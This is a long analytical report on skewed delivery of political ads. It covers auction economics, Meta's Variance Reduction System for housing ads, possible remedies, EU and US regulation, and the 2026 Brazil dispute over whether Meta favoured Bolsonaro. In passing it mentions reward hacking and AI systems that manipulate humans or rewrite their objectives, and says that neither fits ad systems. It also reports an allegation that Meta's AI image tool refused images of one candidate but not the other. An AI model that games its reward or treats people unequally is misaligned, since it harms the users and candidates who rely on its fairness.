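LaCroix concludes that alignment is ultimately a question of governance, not engineering alone. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reach a similar conclusion from economics. Individual preferences alone don't produce a coherent measure of social welfare, so a society must decide collectively which values to pursue, and some people will disagree with the result.

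### Side effects

In an example from AI safety, Amodei and colleagues describe a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. The robot knocks over a vase in its path because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. They call this a negative side effect. A system has no reason to protect anything its objective leaves out, so it may do a lot of damage for a tiny gain. Similarly, in an ad auction, a campaign's ad can be displaced by a rival worth only a cent more.

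Amodei and colleagues say that the real aim of avoiding side effects is to prevent negative externalities, which are also what critics worry about with political ads. One remedy they discuss is to penalize changing the world too much from a baseline. The variance formula in Meta's housing settlement is similar, with the eligible audience as the baseline. Amodei and colleagues warn that the right baseline isn't always obvious, and auditors of ad delivery face the same problem.

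"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" distinguishes side effects from reward hacking, in which a system finds a trick that earns a high score but defeats the purpose of the task. Political skew doesn't fit that description when a campaign asks for clicks, because the clicks from politically aligned users are real.

The robot's designer presumably didn't want a broken vase, so the comparison fails if a platform knows about a political skew and accepts it because it is profitable. In that case, the platform's interests conflict with those of the public or some of its advertisers, but it hasn't misspecified its own objective.

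### Incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an AI system's objective to a contract. No contract covers every situation, and they consider misspecified objectives "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Contracts between people still work because laws and customs fill the gaps. A person hired to move boxes will walk around a vase even if the contract doesn't mention it.

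In US broadcasting, the Equal-Time Rule fills one such gap for political ads. Ali and colleagues explain that the rule, which dates from 1927, requires broadcasters to offer airtime to all candidates for the same office on equivalent terms. It doesn't apply to online platforms, and Ali and colleagues expect that constitutional protections for speech would block an attempt to extend it. An ad auction therefore has no equivalent rule unless the platform adds one.

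Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on economic research about jobs in which only some of the work is easy to measure. If schools pay teachers according to test scores, teachers may spend less time on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. With political ads, clicks are easy to count, but the quality of public debate is hard to measure. This is a reason to consider weakening the reward for clicks instead of trying to assign a value to every missing goal.

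In the example, the platform could do this by using the average click rate of 0.8% for everyone. It would then value the ad at $16 in both groups, so the ad would beat the $15 rival, and the platform wouldn't need to know anyone's politics. But the ad would lose auctions for aligned users whenever a rival was worth between $16 and $20, even though the ad was worth $20 for those users.

### Lessons from recommender systems

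Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or articles a person sees, have a longer history of this problem. Stray and colleagues describe clickbait as one of the earliest recognized examples. Systems that optimized for clicks rewarded attention-grabbing headlines, so companies added other measures, such as the time people spent on a page. Later, they trained models on examples that people had labelled as clickbait.

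Stray and colleagues criticize this approach because companies fix one problem at a time, often after it has become widespread, and address only the problems their designers notice. A political skew is easy to miss because one lost auction looks normal, and the pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of impressions by party.

Researchers have made some progress in adding social goals to these systems. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes how a company could turn a value into something it can measure, using political diversity in a news recommender as the example. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (2026) proposes a method for steering recommendations toward goals such as diversity or editorial values, but leaves live deployment for future work. Lerman cites large field experiments in which changes to social media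 feeds modestly reduced polarization without a large loss of engagement. These results suggest that a platform can pursue a social goal without giving up much, but they don't establish how much it would give up when delivering political ads.

Lerman doubts that adding terms to an engagement objective is enough, because systems learn from behavior they have already influenced. Lerman argues for limits on optimization itself. In a single auction, a limit on reach and a bonus of λ can produce the same result, but the choice between them matters over time. If rival bids rise, a fixed $3 bonus is no longer enough to achieve the required reach, while a fixed limit forces the platform to recalculate the bonus.

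Political ad delivery is a useful case for AI safety because it shows how a system can cause harm that no one intended. Even when the click predictions work as designed and each decision looks reasonable, the overall pattern can give campaigns unequal access to voters.

Skewed ad delivery isn't evidence that AI systems deceive people or develop goals of their own. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reserve the term "strongly strategic" for systems that might rewrite their own objectives or manipulate humans, and nothing in the ad studies suggests such behavior. The clearest deception in the experiments was by the researchers, in the linked-page test.

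### Evidence that would change the diagnosis

For campaigns that want to reach both parties, the 2019 experiments are most consistent with a wrong objective, although they don't rule out wrong predictions. For the electorate, a wrong objective is plausible but unproven, because nobody has established what wider reach is worth. Several findings could change these conclusions:

| Finding | What it would suggest |
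|---|---|
| Non-aligned users in a random sample click much more often than predicted | The predictions are at least partly wrong |
| Campaigns that can turn off relevance optimization, and know about the skew, mostly leave it on | The objective is right for most campaigns |
| Users who review the ads they saw and missed say they are satisfied | The objective is right for users |
| Voters learn just as much with ordinary delivery as with delivery that ignores relevance | Wider reach has little value for voters' knowledge |
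| Identical rivals and accurate predictions still leave a large party gap, and voters are worse informed because of it | The objective is wrong for the electorate |

Internal tests could be the most revealing evidence. Burtch and colleagues show that Meta can compare the audiences of different ads in detail, and in 2019 the company already labelled users by their likely politics. It was therefore able to measure at least a rough political skew.

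If internal documents showed that Meta had found a large skew, understood its cost to campaigns and left the system unchanged, it would be hard to keep calling the skew unintended. Internal tests that showed accurate predictions and little harm to campaigns or voters would support Meta's case.

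## Correcting the skew and counting the cost

The main example of a platform correcting delivery skew comes from housing ads. In June 2022, Meta settled a lawsuit in which the US Justice Department alleged that Meta's targeting and delivery of housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other protected characteristics. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) covers ads for homes, mortgages, home insurance and appraisals on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. Meta denied wrongdoing, paid a civil penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build a system that would bring the actual audience of each housing ad closer to its eligible audience.

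### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta calls the result the Variance Reduction System, or VRS. It corrects for sex and estimated race while an ad is running:

1. The advertiser declares that the ad is about housing. Meta also looks for housing ads that advertisers haven't declared.
2. Meta estimates the baseline, each group's normal share of ad traffic, from a sample of about 6,000 users in the eligible audience.
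3. As the ad runs, Meta regularly counts its impressions by group, adding random noise to protect users' privacy.
4. Meta compares these counts with the baseline, using the variance formula.
5. A machine-learning model raises or lowers a multiplier on the ad's bid. The model receives the latest variance and an embedding of the user, but not the user's race or sex.
6. Meta repeats the measurement and the adjustment until the ad ends.

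The system has to overshoot to make up for early skew. Suppose women are half of the eligible audience but receive 650 of an ad's first 1,000 impressions, a variance of 0.15. If the ad gets 3,000 impressions, women must receive 850 of the remaining 2,000, or 42.5%, for the final audience to match the baseline. If the ad stops early, the system has no time to make this correction. In tests by Imana and colleagues, the VRS began to take effect only after a few hours.

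### The targets and the outside review

In January 2023, Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets for "coverage", the percentage of housing ads whose variance stays within a limit. The table shows the targets and Meta's results for May to August 2024, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Variance limit | Target, ads with 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, ads with over 1,000 impressions | Result |
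|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta proposed and paid the outside reviewer, a consulting firm called Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. For each ad, Guidehouse received the baseline and delivered impressions for each group, along with Meta's variance figure. It recalculated the coverage and matched Meta's results on every measure. This confirms Meta's arithmetic, but not the totals used in it. Guidehouse had no data on individual users or on costs, and it ran no test ads.

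Guidehouse created an artificial dataset to examine Meta's methods and found that coverage depends on how confident Meta must be before it assigns someone a race. It considered Meta's 50% threshold reasonable because that is standard practice. But at the same threshold, almost half of the people labelled Black in the North Carolina data were White, so an ad could meet the target on estimated race while its audience was more skewed by actual race.

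### The system's status in late 2026

When the targets were announced, the Justice Department said court oversight would last through June 27, 2026. The agreement binds Meta only during its term, so unless the parties extended it, Meta has been free since that date to change the system or switch it off.

It is unclear whether Meta has done either. The Justice Department's web page on the case, dated January 2025, lists five reviewer reports, the last revised in December 2024. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a guide for developers updated a month before the term ended, still restricts the targeting of housing ads but doesn't mention the VRS. An auditor can check whether the system is still running by repeating Imana and colleagues' experiment.

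### What the correction cost

Imana and colleagues ran each of their ads twice, once with a housing label, which switched on the VRS, and once without. None of the ads was about housing, because Meta can reject housing ads that lack the label. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. The researchers tested each one for race and for gender on three audiences, which made 36 pairs of ads. Each ad had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours with the traffic objective.

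The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests without the VRS. With the VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. There was little gender skew to correct, since the variance by gender was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads that ran with the VRS. This biases the comparison in the system's favor, because it measures the corrected ads against their own average. But the estimate closely matches the makeup of the lists after Meta matched them to accounts, so the improvement is probably real.

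The VRS reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.82% on average and raised the cost per person reached by 12.02%. Most of the cost increase follows from the drop in reach, because reaching 9.82% fewer people for the same money raises the cost per person by about 11%. An advertiser who had paid $1,500 to reach 100,000 people would pay about $1,680 to reach the same number.

The two versions of each ad went to different people so that they wouldn't compete with each other, but this means different advertisers may have been bidding for each audience. The test also can't separate the effect of the VRS from that of anything else the housing label changes. The 12% is therefore a reasonable estimate for small ads like these, but making delivery fairer could cost more or less for other ads.

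Meta had voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads, where it had much less effect. When the researchers labelled the hair-product ad as housing, 43% to 44% of its audience was Black. With an employment or credit label, the figure was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% with no label. The variance stayed above 10%. This comparison used only one ad, but the result was similar for all three audiences. The settlement set no targets for jobs or credit, which may explain the difference.

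### Exempting the largest ads

The coverage targets are percentages of ads, not of people. Meta can meet the 81% target for race while leaving 19% of the larger ads uncorrected, and the targets don't restrict which ones.

Imana and colleagues calculated how much this could matter, using about 33,000 political ads from 2024 as a stand-in for housing ads. A few very large ads accounted for most of the 1.3 billion impressions. Exempting the largest 19% of ads would therefore exempt 78.9% of impressions, or about 1.03 billion, compared with about 19% if the exempt ads were chosen at random.

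This is a loophole in the targets, but there is no evidence that Meta has used it. The reviewer could check for this, because Meta's data included the number of impressions for each ad. Imana and colleagues recommend separate targets for ads of different sizes. Another solution would be to weight each ad by the number of people it reached. Any similar rule for political ads would need one of these safeguards, since the calculation used real political ads.

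### Levelling down

A correction can also make an audience more even without helping anyone, which researchers call "levelling down". Suppose an ad reaches 600 women and 400 men, and the baseline is an even split. If the platform cuts the number of women to 400, the variance by reach falls from 0.10 to zero, but 200 fewer women see the ad and no more men do. If it cuts both groups to 300, the variance is still zero and both groups are worse off.

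Imana and colleagues looked for this in six tests of the hair-product ad. In four, the VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups being compared. In another, one group lost a lot of exposure and the other didn't gain as much.

Both groups can lose reach only if prices rise or part of the budget goes unspent. Otherwise, money saved on one group is spent on the other. In most of these six tests, the cost of reaching each group rose.

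Baumann and colleagues had found the same risk in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery* (2024), which simulated simplified ad markets. According to Imana and colleagues, the simulations show that fairness rules can equalize access by reducing it unless the platform shares the cost or must keep total impressions from falling. The settlement did not require the platform to do either.

### Splitting the budget

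An advertiser can control the balance more directly by running a separate ad campaign for each group, with its own budget. Suppose a Democratic campaign has $600, and its ad costs $12 to reach 1,000 Democrats and $20 to reach 1,000 Republicans.

| How the $600 is spent | Democrats reached | Republicans reached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the cheaper group | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| $300 on each party | 25,000 | 15,000 | 40,000 |
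| $225 on Democrats, $375 on Republicans | 18,750 | 18,750 | 37,500 |

Splitting the money equally doesn't produce an equal audience. The advertiser has to adjust each group's budget for its price:

> Group's share of budget = (target share of audience × price) ÷ sum of the same product for all groups

For Republicans, this is (0.5 × $20) ÷ (0.5 × $20 + 0.5 × $12), or 62.5% of the budget. The evenly split audience is a quarter smaller than the all-Democratic one. Reaching 50,000 people with an even split would cost $800, a third more than the original budget. Prices also rise as a campaign reaches more of a group, so the advertiser would have to keep adjusting the budgets.

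Imana and colleagues compared this approach with the VRS in another 36 experiments. They divided $20 equally among campaigns aimed at Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and ran a single VRS ad with the same total budget. The split campaigns usually reached more people of each race and gender, at a lower cost per person. The VRS therefore costs more because of how Meta built it, not because a balanced audience has to cost more. But this comparison doesn't show that splitting is cheaper than leaving an ad uncorrected.

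### A state agency's trial on Google

The trial by Corpus and Koenecke suggests that splitting campaigns costs more than leaving them as they are. The state agency they worked with ran two campaigns on Google Search, one set to maximize clicks and the other to maximize "conversions", meaning further clicks on useful links within the agency's site. The original campaigns ran for 31 weeks in 2024 and the split versions for six weeks in early 2025.

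Google lets advertisers target men or women, but not users of unknown gender on their own. Separate campaigns for men and women would therefore have excluded everyone whose gender Google couldn't infer. To include these users, the researchers alternated between pairing a campaign for women with one for men and unknown users, and pairing a campaign for men with one for women and unknown users.

The table gives men's share of impressions among users labelled male or female. The agency wanted 50%.

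| Targeting | Clicks campaign | Conversions campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone (original) | 55.0% | 48.6% |
| One gender plus unknown users | 54.7% | 49.4% |
| One gender only | 52.2% | 52.6% |

In the clicks campaign, including unknown users changed the skew by only 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. Targeting one gender at a time removed more than half of the skew in that campaign, but in the conversions campaign it turned a slight tilt toward women into a larger tilt toward men.

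The researchers used single-gender targeting and divided the budget equally between men and women, which balanced spending better than delivery. In the clicks campaign, men accounted for 49.9% of the spending but 52.2% of the impressions, because women cost more to reach and the researchers didn't adjust the budget for price.

Narrower targeting also cost more. Impressions were cheapest when the agency targeted everyone and most expensive when it targeted one gender alone. Including users of unknown gender led to a cost between those two, and narrowed the price gap between women and men. The original campaigns ran in different months from the split ones, so seasonal prices may explain part of the increase. The comparison between the two kinds of split is more reliable because they ran in the same six weeks.

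Corpus and Koenecke describe including unknown users as a useful middle ground. That seems right for cost and for not excluding people, but the evidence that it makes delivery more even is weak.

### What changes when the ads are political

These tests balanced audiences by race or gender, not by party, so any judgment about remedies for political ads has to rely on how the auction works and on the 2019 political ad experiments.

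A system like the VRS also can't correct a skew that comes from the advertiser's own targeting. The settlement largely avoided this problem, because housing advertisers can't target by gender, narrow the age range or use lookalike audiences. Meta puts political ads in a special category too, but doesn't restrict their audience options. If a campaign uploads a list of its supporters, its eligible audience consists of supporters, and the system has nothing to correct. This would be common, since most presidential ad impressions in Allcott and colleagues' 2020 study came from ads that used the advertiser's own data.

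The table lists seven possible remedies. "None" in the last column means the remedy can run without political data, although an auditor would still need some of that data to check whether it worked.

| Remedy | Who pays | Political data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach objective | The campaign, in lost clicks | None |
| Frequency cap | The campaign, as each new person costs more | None |
| Split budget | The campaign | A party label for each targeted user |
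| Bid multiplier | The campaign, unless the platform covers the increase | Party totals for the eligible audience and the ad's viewers |
| Random delivery | The campaign, in lost clicks, and probably the platform | None |
| Separate auction | The platform, if commercial ads would have paid more | None |
| Equal prices | The platform, or campaigns whose ads were cheaper | None |

### Remedies that campaigns can use themselves

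Choosing the reach objective is the easiest remedy and a sensible default for a campaign that wants both sides to see its ads. It probably won't be enough, because Ali and colleagues found that reaching the other side cost more even with it. A platform could require this objective for all political ads, but campaigns seeking donations would lose clicks and could respond by targeting only their supporters.

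A **frequency cap** limits how often one person sees an ad. It helps only when the budget buys more impressions than the cap allows for aligned users. If a targeted audience includes 100,000 aligned users and the cap is one impression per person, the platform can still deliver all of a 50,000-impression campaign to aligned users. If the campaign buys 150,000 impressions, at least 50,000 must go to other people. The cap does least for small campaigns, which often have the least to spend on fixing the problem. A campaign could also get around the cap by running several copies of the same ad, unless the cap applies to all of its ads together.

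**Splitting the budget** by party gives a campaign the most control. The campaign can use the voter file in states with public party registration, but elsewhere it has to rely on the platform's guesses or its own. Just as a split by gender leaves out users of unknown gender, a split between Democrats and Republicans leaves out voters who aren't registered with a party. These may be the voters the campaign most wants to persuade.

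Errors in the labels could also do more damage here than in an audit. Suppose 10% of the people on a Democratic campaign's "Republican" list are really Democrats. They are the cheapest people on the list for the campaign to reach, so the platform will tend to show them the ad first. If the budget covers only a tenth of the list, most of the money meant for Republicans could go to Democrats. Even with perfect labels, the platform can pick the Republicans who are most like Democrats. A budget that covers more of the list reduces both problems.

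### Remedies that need the platform

A political version of the VRS would use a **bid multiplier**, such as the 1.25 that let the ad in the $2 example match its rival among non-aligned users. Campaigns probably couldn't set one themselves, since Meta says that advertisers can't use bid multipliers in a special ad category. Labeling a political ad as housing to get the VRS wouldn't help much, because the system corrects for sex and race, not party, and Meta may pause ads with the wrong label.

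To correct the skew, the platform would have to estimate the politics of everyone in the eligible audience and decide what balance to aim for. Both would give it more power over campaigns. It would also have to decide who pays for the correction. Imana and colleagues suggest changing how the auction ranks or prices ads so that the platform bears part of the cost.

Campaigns could exploit such a subsidy by lowering their bids. In the $2 example, the platform would add $3 per 1,000 impressions to match the $15 rival among non-aligned users. If the campaign cuts its bid to $1.60, the ad is worth $16 among aligned users and still wins there. Among non-aligned users it is worth only $9.60, so the platform would have to add $5.40. Capping the subsidy would limit this exploitation but leave some skew in place.

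With **random delivery**, the platform would choose people at random from the targeted audience, ignoring its predictions about who will respond. This is the most direct way to remove skew caused by those predictions, and the platform wouldn't need to know anyone's politics. It is also easy to audit, because two ads with the same targeting should reach the same mix of people, apart from chance differences.

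The campaign would get fewer clicks. If aligned and non-aligned users are equally numerous in the $2 example, 1,000 random impressions bring 8 clicks instead of 10. At a CPM of $15, the cost per click rises from $1.50 to about $1.88, and campaigns that want donations could reasonably object to that increase.

If the ad still has to win an ordinary auction for each person the lottery picks, it would lose the people whom competing advertisers value most, and the skew would partly return. To deliver the ad randomly, the platform has to guarantee the impression and charge for it some other way.

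A milder option would be to let users switch off relevance for political ads, as Imana and colleagues suggest for housing, job and credit ads. But the people who switched it off might be those who already follow both sides.

A **separate auction** would reserve some slots for political ads, so campaigns wouldn't compete with retailers. This could reduce a gender skew that arises because retailers bid more for women, but it would do little about a party skew. Suppose a Democratic ad is worth $20 among Democrats and $12 among Republicans, and the values are reversed for a Republican ad. If only these two ads compete, each wins every slot shown to its own party. Businesses might also try to pass off commercial ads as political if the reserved slots were cheaper.

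Charging campaigns equal prices for the same audience would remove the penalty for reaching the other side. On the first day of the week-long test, a thousand impressions among conservatives cost $15.39 for the Sanders ad and $10.98 for the Trump ad. If both campaigns paid the midpoint, about $13.19, the Sanders campaign would pay 14% less and the Trump campaign 20% more.

However, a common price doesn't change who sees the ad if the platform still chooses the audience, and it could even create a new skew. If the platform earns $13.19 from a political ad whoever sees it, it makes the most money by showing the ad to the people for whom other advertisers bid least. Those people might be poorer, or mostly men.

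Equal prices and random delivery would therefore work better together. Random delivery would stop the platform from choosing the people who are cheapest to reach, and equal prices would let the campaign buy impressions that it would have lost in an auction. For a campaign that targets a whole state, this combination could remove most of the delivery skew without using any record of users' politics. It wouldn't help voters the campaign had left off its target list.

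## Arranging access, legal powers and independent checks

A regulator who ordered one of these remedies would have to check that the platform had applied it. Campaigns and researchers have the same problem when they want to know whether a skew exists. What any of them can find out depends mostly on their access.

### Four levels of access

The table compares an ordinary advertiser, a user of public archives, a vetted researcher (someone a regulator has approved to receive unpublished platform data), and an auditor who has the auction logs and can run experiments on the platform.

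| Question | Advertiser | Archive user | Vetted researcher | Auditor with logs and experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an ad's content change who sees it? | Yes, for test ads | No | Partly | Yes |
| Did real parties reach different audiences or pay different prices? | No | Yes, roughly | Yes | Yes |
| Did targeting or delivery cause the difference? | Only for test ads | No | Often | Yes |
| Are the platform's predictions accurate? | No | No | Only for people who saw the ad | Yes |
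| Did the skew change votes? | No | No | Only weak evidence | Yes, if the experiment is large enough |
| What would a correction cost? | Only with tools open to advertisers | No | By simulation | Yes |

An advertiser can run paired ads and vary the budget or objective, and can also test how a platform reviews ads. Before Brazil's October 2026 election, Amnesty International submitted ads containing election disinformation to Facebook (*Brazil*, 2026). Facebook accepted more than half and flagged the others, but did not reject them outright as disinformation. The test shows which ads could pass review, but not who would have seen them.

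Archives cover real campaigns and are useful for finding violations visible in an ad's own record. *Did Meta interfere in Brazil’s presidential election?* (Walsh, 2026) reports that researchers found more than 1,600 illegal political ads on Meta during the 2026 campaign, almost all paid for in dollars and shown up to 171.1 million times. But archive users can't tell whether the advertiser or the platform chose an ad's audience.

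A vetted researcher could compare each ad's eligible audience with the people who saw it, which would account for most of the targeting that outsiders cannot see. Checking the platform's predictions of who will click is harder, because there is no click data for people who never saw the ad. The researcher also depends on the platform to prepare the data, and may not notice if something is missing.

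Only an auditor who can run experiments could fill that gap or measure the effect on votes. The 2020 study by Allcott and colleagues came close, but Meta took part voluntarily. The reviewer in the housing settlement worked under a legal agreement but still received only group totals.

### What EU law requires

The EU has done the most to make access a legal right. Its regulation on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, has applied in full since October 10, 2025. It covers delivery as well as targeting, because it defines "ad-delivery techniques" as the automated use of personal data to increase a political ad's circulation, reach or visibility.

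Article 18 allows a platform to use personal data for targeting or delivering online political ads only if three conditions hold:

- The platform or advertiser that controls the data collected it from the person concerned.
- That person gave explicit consent to its use for political advertising specifically.
- The technique involves no profiling based on sensitive data, which includes political opinions.

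The ban on sensitive profiling applies even with consent. This is a problem for ad auctions, because predicting clicks from a record of someone's behavior is profiling. If the record includes pages of politicians the person follows, the profiling probably uses political opinions too. It is less clear whether the ban covers an embedding that has no explicit political label but correlates with political opinions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can be sensitive if it reveals a protected characteristic indirectly, so a platform could hardly assume that the ban doesn't cover its embeddings.

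The regulation also requires every political ad to carry a label that names the sponsor and discloses any use of targeting or delivery techniques. Under Article 19, those who use these techniques must keep records of that use, explain the main parameters and publish the results of a yearly risk assessment. Fines can reach 6% of annual worldwide turnover.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) adds duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not they sell political ads.

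| DSA rule | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Article 39, ad archive | Each ad's sponsor, dates, main targeting criteria and number of people reached | No prices, objectives or predictions |
| Articles 34 and 35, risk assessment | A yearly assessment of risks to elections, including those from ad systems, and steps to reduce them | The platform assesses itself |
| Article 37, independent audit | A yearly outside check that the platform follows the DSA | The platform pays the auditor |
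| Article 40, data access | Unpublished data for vetted researchers, and explanations of algorithms for regulators | Slow for researchers, who get no power to run experiments |

Researchers have been able to request unpublished data since October 29, 2025. The European Commission's rules give ad prices and A/B test results as examples of what they can request. The researcher applies to a national regulator, which is Ireland's for Meta, Google and TikTok. The regulator can take up to 80 working days (16 weeks) to decide. The platform then has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that handing it over would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative. Because the regulator's decision alone can take longer than most campaigns last, the procedure is better suited to studying a past election than to settling a dispute during a current one.

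Self-reported data can also be plentiful without answering the question. In *When transparency falls short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.58 billion content moderation decisions that eight large platforms had reported to a DSA database around the 2024 European election. They found no meaningful change in the reported patterns, but couldn't tell whether the platforms had made no adjustments or the database's structure had hidden them. Earlier research they cite found that platforms left out many optional details and that their entries didn't match their own transparency reports. An audit of ad delivery should therefore make the important fields compulsory and compare the entries with the original logs.

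### Platforms that stopped selling political ads

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop serving political ads in the EU before the new regulation applied. Meta made a similar announcement in July 2025 and ended political, electoral and social-issue ads there that October. Both companies blamed legal uncertainty and the difficulty of complying. Google also objected that the regulation defined political advertising too broadly.

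The withdrawals appear to have lasted. In March 2026, Dutch News was still reporting on Meta's ban and on ads that had got past it. In September 2026, Tessa and colleagues wrote in the past tense about Facebook, Instagram and YouTube allowing political ads in the EU, and added that X and TikTok don't allow them there either.

The EU therefore has strong rules on the delivery of political ads, but they apply to few large platforms. Auditors can no longer run approved partisan ads on Meta or Google there, and new archive studies would mostly cover ads that escaped the ban. Parties still publish ordinary posts, but ad archives don't record who sees them. An auditor could use vetted access to request data from the 2024 campaign, if the platforms have kept it, or run paired commercial ads to check whether an ad's content still affects who sees it.

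The withdrawals affect the DSA's duties less, because a platform that refuses campaign ads must still carry out a risk assessment. Legislators who want a lasting source of evidence should base the duty on the platform's role in elections and cover ordinary posts as well as paid ads.

### The United States and the 2026 midterms

No US federal law requires platforms to keep a public archive of political ads, explain how they deliver those ads or give researchers data. Federal rules do require many online campaign ads to name who paid for them. Congress has considered broader requirements since 2017, when senators introduced the Honest Ads Act, but has not passed the bill. Meta's US archive is largely voluntary, so the company could reduce what it publishes.

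Some states have tried to fill the gap with their own disclosure laws, but the results have been mixed. In 2019, a federal appeals court blocked Maryland from enforcing a law that required news sites and other online publishers to post details of political ads. Washington State requires platforms to disclose which audiences political ads targeted and reached, which is closer to what an auditor needs. However, Meta and Google don't sell those political ads there.

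Constitutional protection for speech also limits what a legislature can demand. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of its main feed as protected expression, but it did not decide whether the same is true of algorithms that respond only to how users behave. An ad auction driven by predicted clicks may be closer to the second kind, so courts might uphold a law requiring records of auctions where they would strike down one dictating the results.

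For the 2026 midterms, Meta barred new political and social-issue ads from October 27 through November 3. Hutchinson reports that ads that had already been shown at least once could keep running. Advertisers could pause or restart these ads and change their bids, budgets and end dates, but couldn't edit their content, placement, targeting or optimization.

These rules allow a test in the final week. An auditor could give every copy of every ad a few impressions before the deadline, pause them all, and restart them together. The freeze removes one source of noise, since rival campaigns can't change their ads' content or targeting during the test. But the auditor can't replace a faulty ad, so it makes sense to prepare more copies than the test needs.

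### The dispute in Brazil

In Brazil's 2026 election, an accusation came before anyone had arranged an audit. Flávio Bolsonaro won 47% of the vote in the first round on October 4, and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won 45%. The runoff was three weeks later.

Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court and the data protection authority that Meta was favoring Bolsonaro. *Brazil's Lula wins electoral court challenge against Meta* (Savarese, 2026) describes the main claims. The campaign said that Meta had cut the reach of its ads and ordinary posts without justification, while accounts and ads associated with Bolsonaro got artificially high visibility. It also said that Meta's AI tool refused to create campaign images of Lula but would create them for Bolsonaro. The campaign wanted Meta to double the campaign's reach as a remedy.

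On October 15, Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally. Meta could not reduce the distribution of political content, restrict searches or remove posts in ways that created an imbalance between the candidates, and its AI tool had to apply identical criteria to both. The fine for disobeying was 500,000 reais ($98,000) a day. A majority of the court backed the order the next day (Morales, 2026, *Brazil Court Backs Equal Treatment by Meta*).

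WGAU's *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil* (2026) reports that Meta admitted several faults but denied bias. One fault froze view counts on Instagram videos in over 100 countries, although Meta said that distribution stayed normal. Another disrupted the creation of ads from existing Instagram posts in one of Meta's tools for a day. A loophole in the rules for Meta's AI tool let users create images of Bolsonaro for a day longer than images of Lula. Meta didn't explain why its systems had recommended Bolsonaro's Instagram and WhatsApp channels, although Brazil's election rules prohibit such recommendations.

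Meta also said that about 70% of the measures on Lula's accounts followed court orders (Morales, 2026, *Meta Admits Lula Glitches, Denies Bias*). This is weak evidence of equal treatment, because Meta took the other 30% or so for other reasons, and the figure doesn't show how many measures Bolsonaro's accounts faced.

Most of these incidents don't involve delivery skew. In some, campaigns couldn't create ads, so they had nothing to enter in the auction. Others involved recommended accounts, which aren't ads.

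| Accusation | System involved | State of the evidence | Records that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lula's campaign couldn't promote existing posts | Ad creation tool | Meta admits a fault, but the parties dispute its cause | Error logs for all advertisers, and both campaigns' attempts to promote posts |
| Meta recommended Bolsonaro's accounts | Account recommendations | Meta's October 16 statement left this unexplained | Recommendation logs for both candidates, and dated lists of excluded accounts |
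| Meta cut the reach of Lula's posts | Ranking of ordinary posts | Meta says only the view counter failed | Original view logs, and any limits on the accounts |
| The AI tool refused images of Lula | AI filters | Meta admits a temporary difference | Dated versions of the filter rules |
| Lula's ads lost auctions or cost more because of Meta's predictions | Ad delivery | None of the admitted faults shows this | Auction logs, and paired ads for both candidates |

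The blocked promotion is the best documented incident. Walsh, who is strongly critical of Meta, summarizes reports by the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo that the block lasted almost 24 hours from October 9 and that Lula lost an estimated 1.3 million views as a result. Meta first blamed an outage on October 7, then a software update on October 9. Bolsonaro's campaign reportedly kept using the same feature throughout, which looks suspicious. Meta said the fault was limited to one of its tools, so the two accounts could both be true if the campaigns reached the feature through different tools. The error logs would show whether they did. Folha also reported leaked messages in which Meta employees acknowledged the restrictions on Lula's accounts and engineers attributed them to system failures.

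The lost views alone almost certainly couldn't decide the election, although Walsh argues that bias on this scale could. At the most precise US estimate, 1.3 million views yield about 450 votes, and the much higher Mexican estimate gives only about 30,000. By comparison, two percentage points of the first-round vote in Brazil are more than two million votes.

Ordinary delivery skew wouldn't prove favoritism either. In the published version of Ali and colleagues' linked-page test, both sides faced a similar penalty for reaching the other's supporters. Supporting the accusation would require showing that Lula's penalty among Bolsonaro supporters was clearly larger than Bolsonaro's among Lula supporters.

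The two sides also meant different things by equality. Meta said it applied the same rules to everyone, while the judge's order prohibited actions that created an imbalance. An auction with the same rules for both candidates can deliver their ads very unequally, so Meta could be right about its rules and still fail a test based on results.

Within days, the two sides were arguing about proof. Meta had told the court that its criteria were "auditable by the Electoral Court", but *Meta acknowledges the reduced reach of Lula's profiles* (Teodoro, 2026) reports that Lula's campaign saw no concrete evidence that the faults had affected other candidates to a similar degree. The government asked prosecutors and the data protection authority to pursue an audit of Meta's automated systems, according to *Governo acionou ANPD e MPF para apurar se Meta violou leis digitais* (Marques, 2026). *TSE manda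 a Meta comprovar que dá igualdade de tratamento* (Jordão, 2026) reports that on October 19 Bellizze ordered Meta to prove it was treating the candidates equally. Lula's campaign said Meta was ignoring the original order. Meta replied that it had complied, according to *O que a Meta disse ao TSE sobre suspeita de favorecimento* (Panho, 2026).

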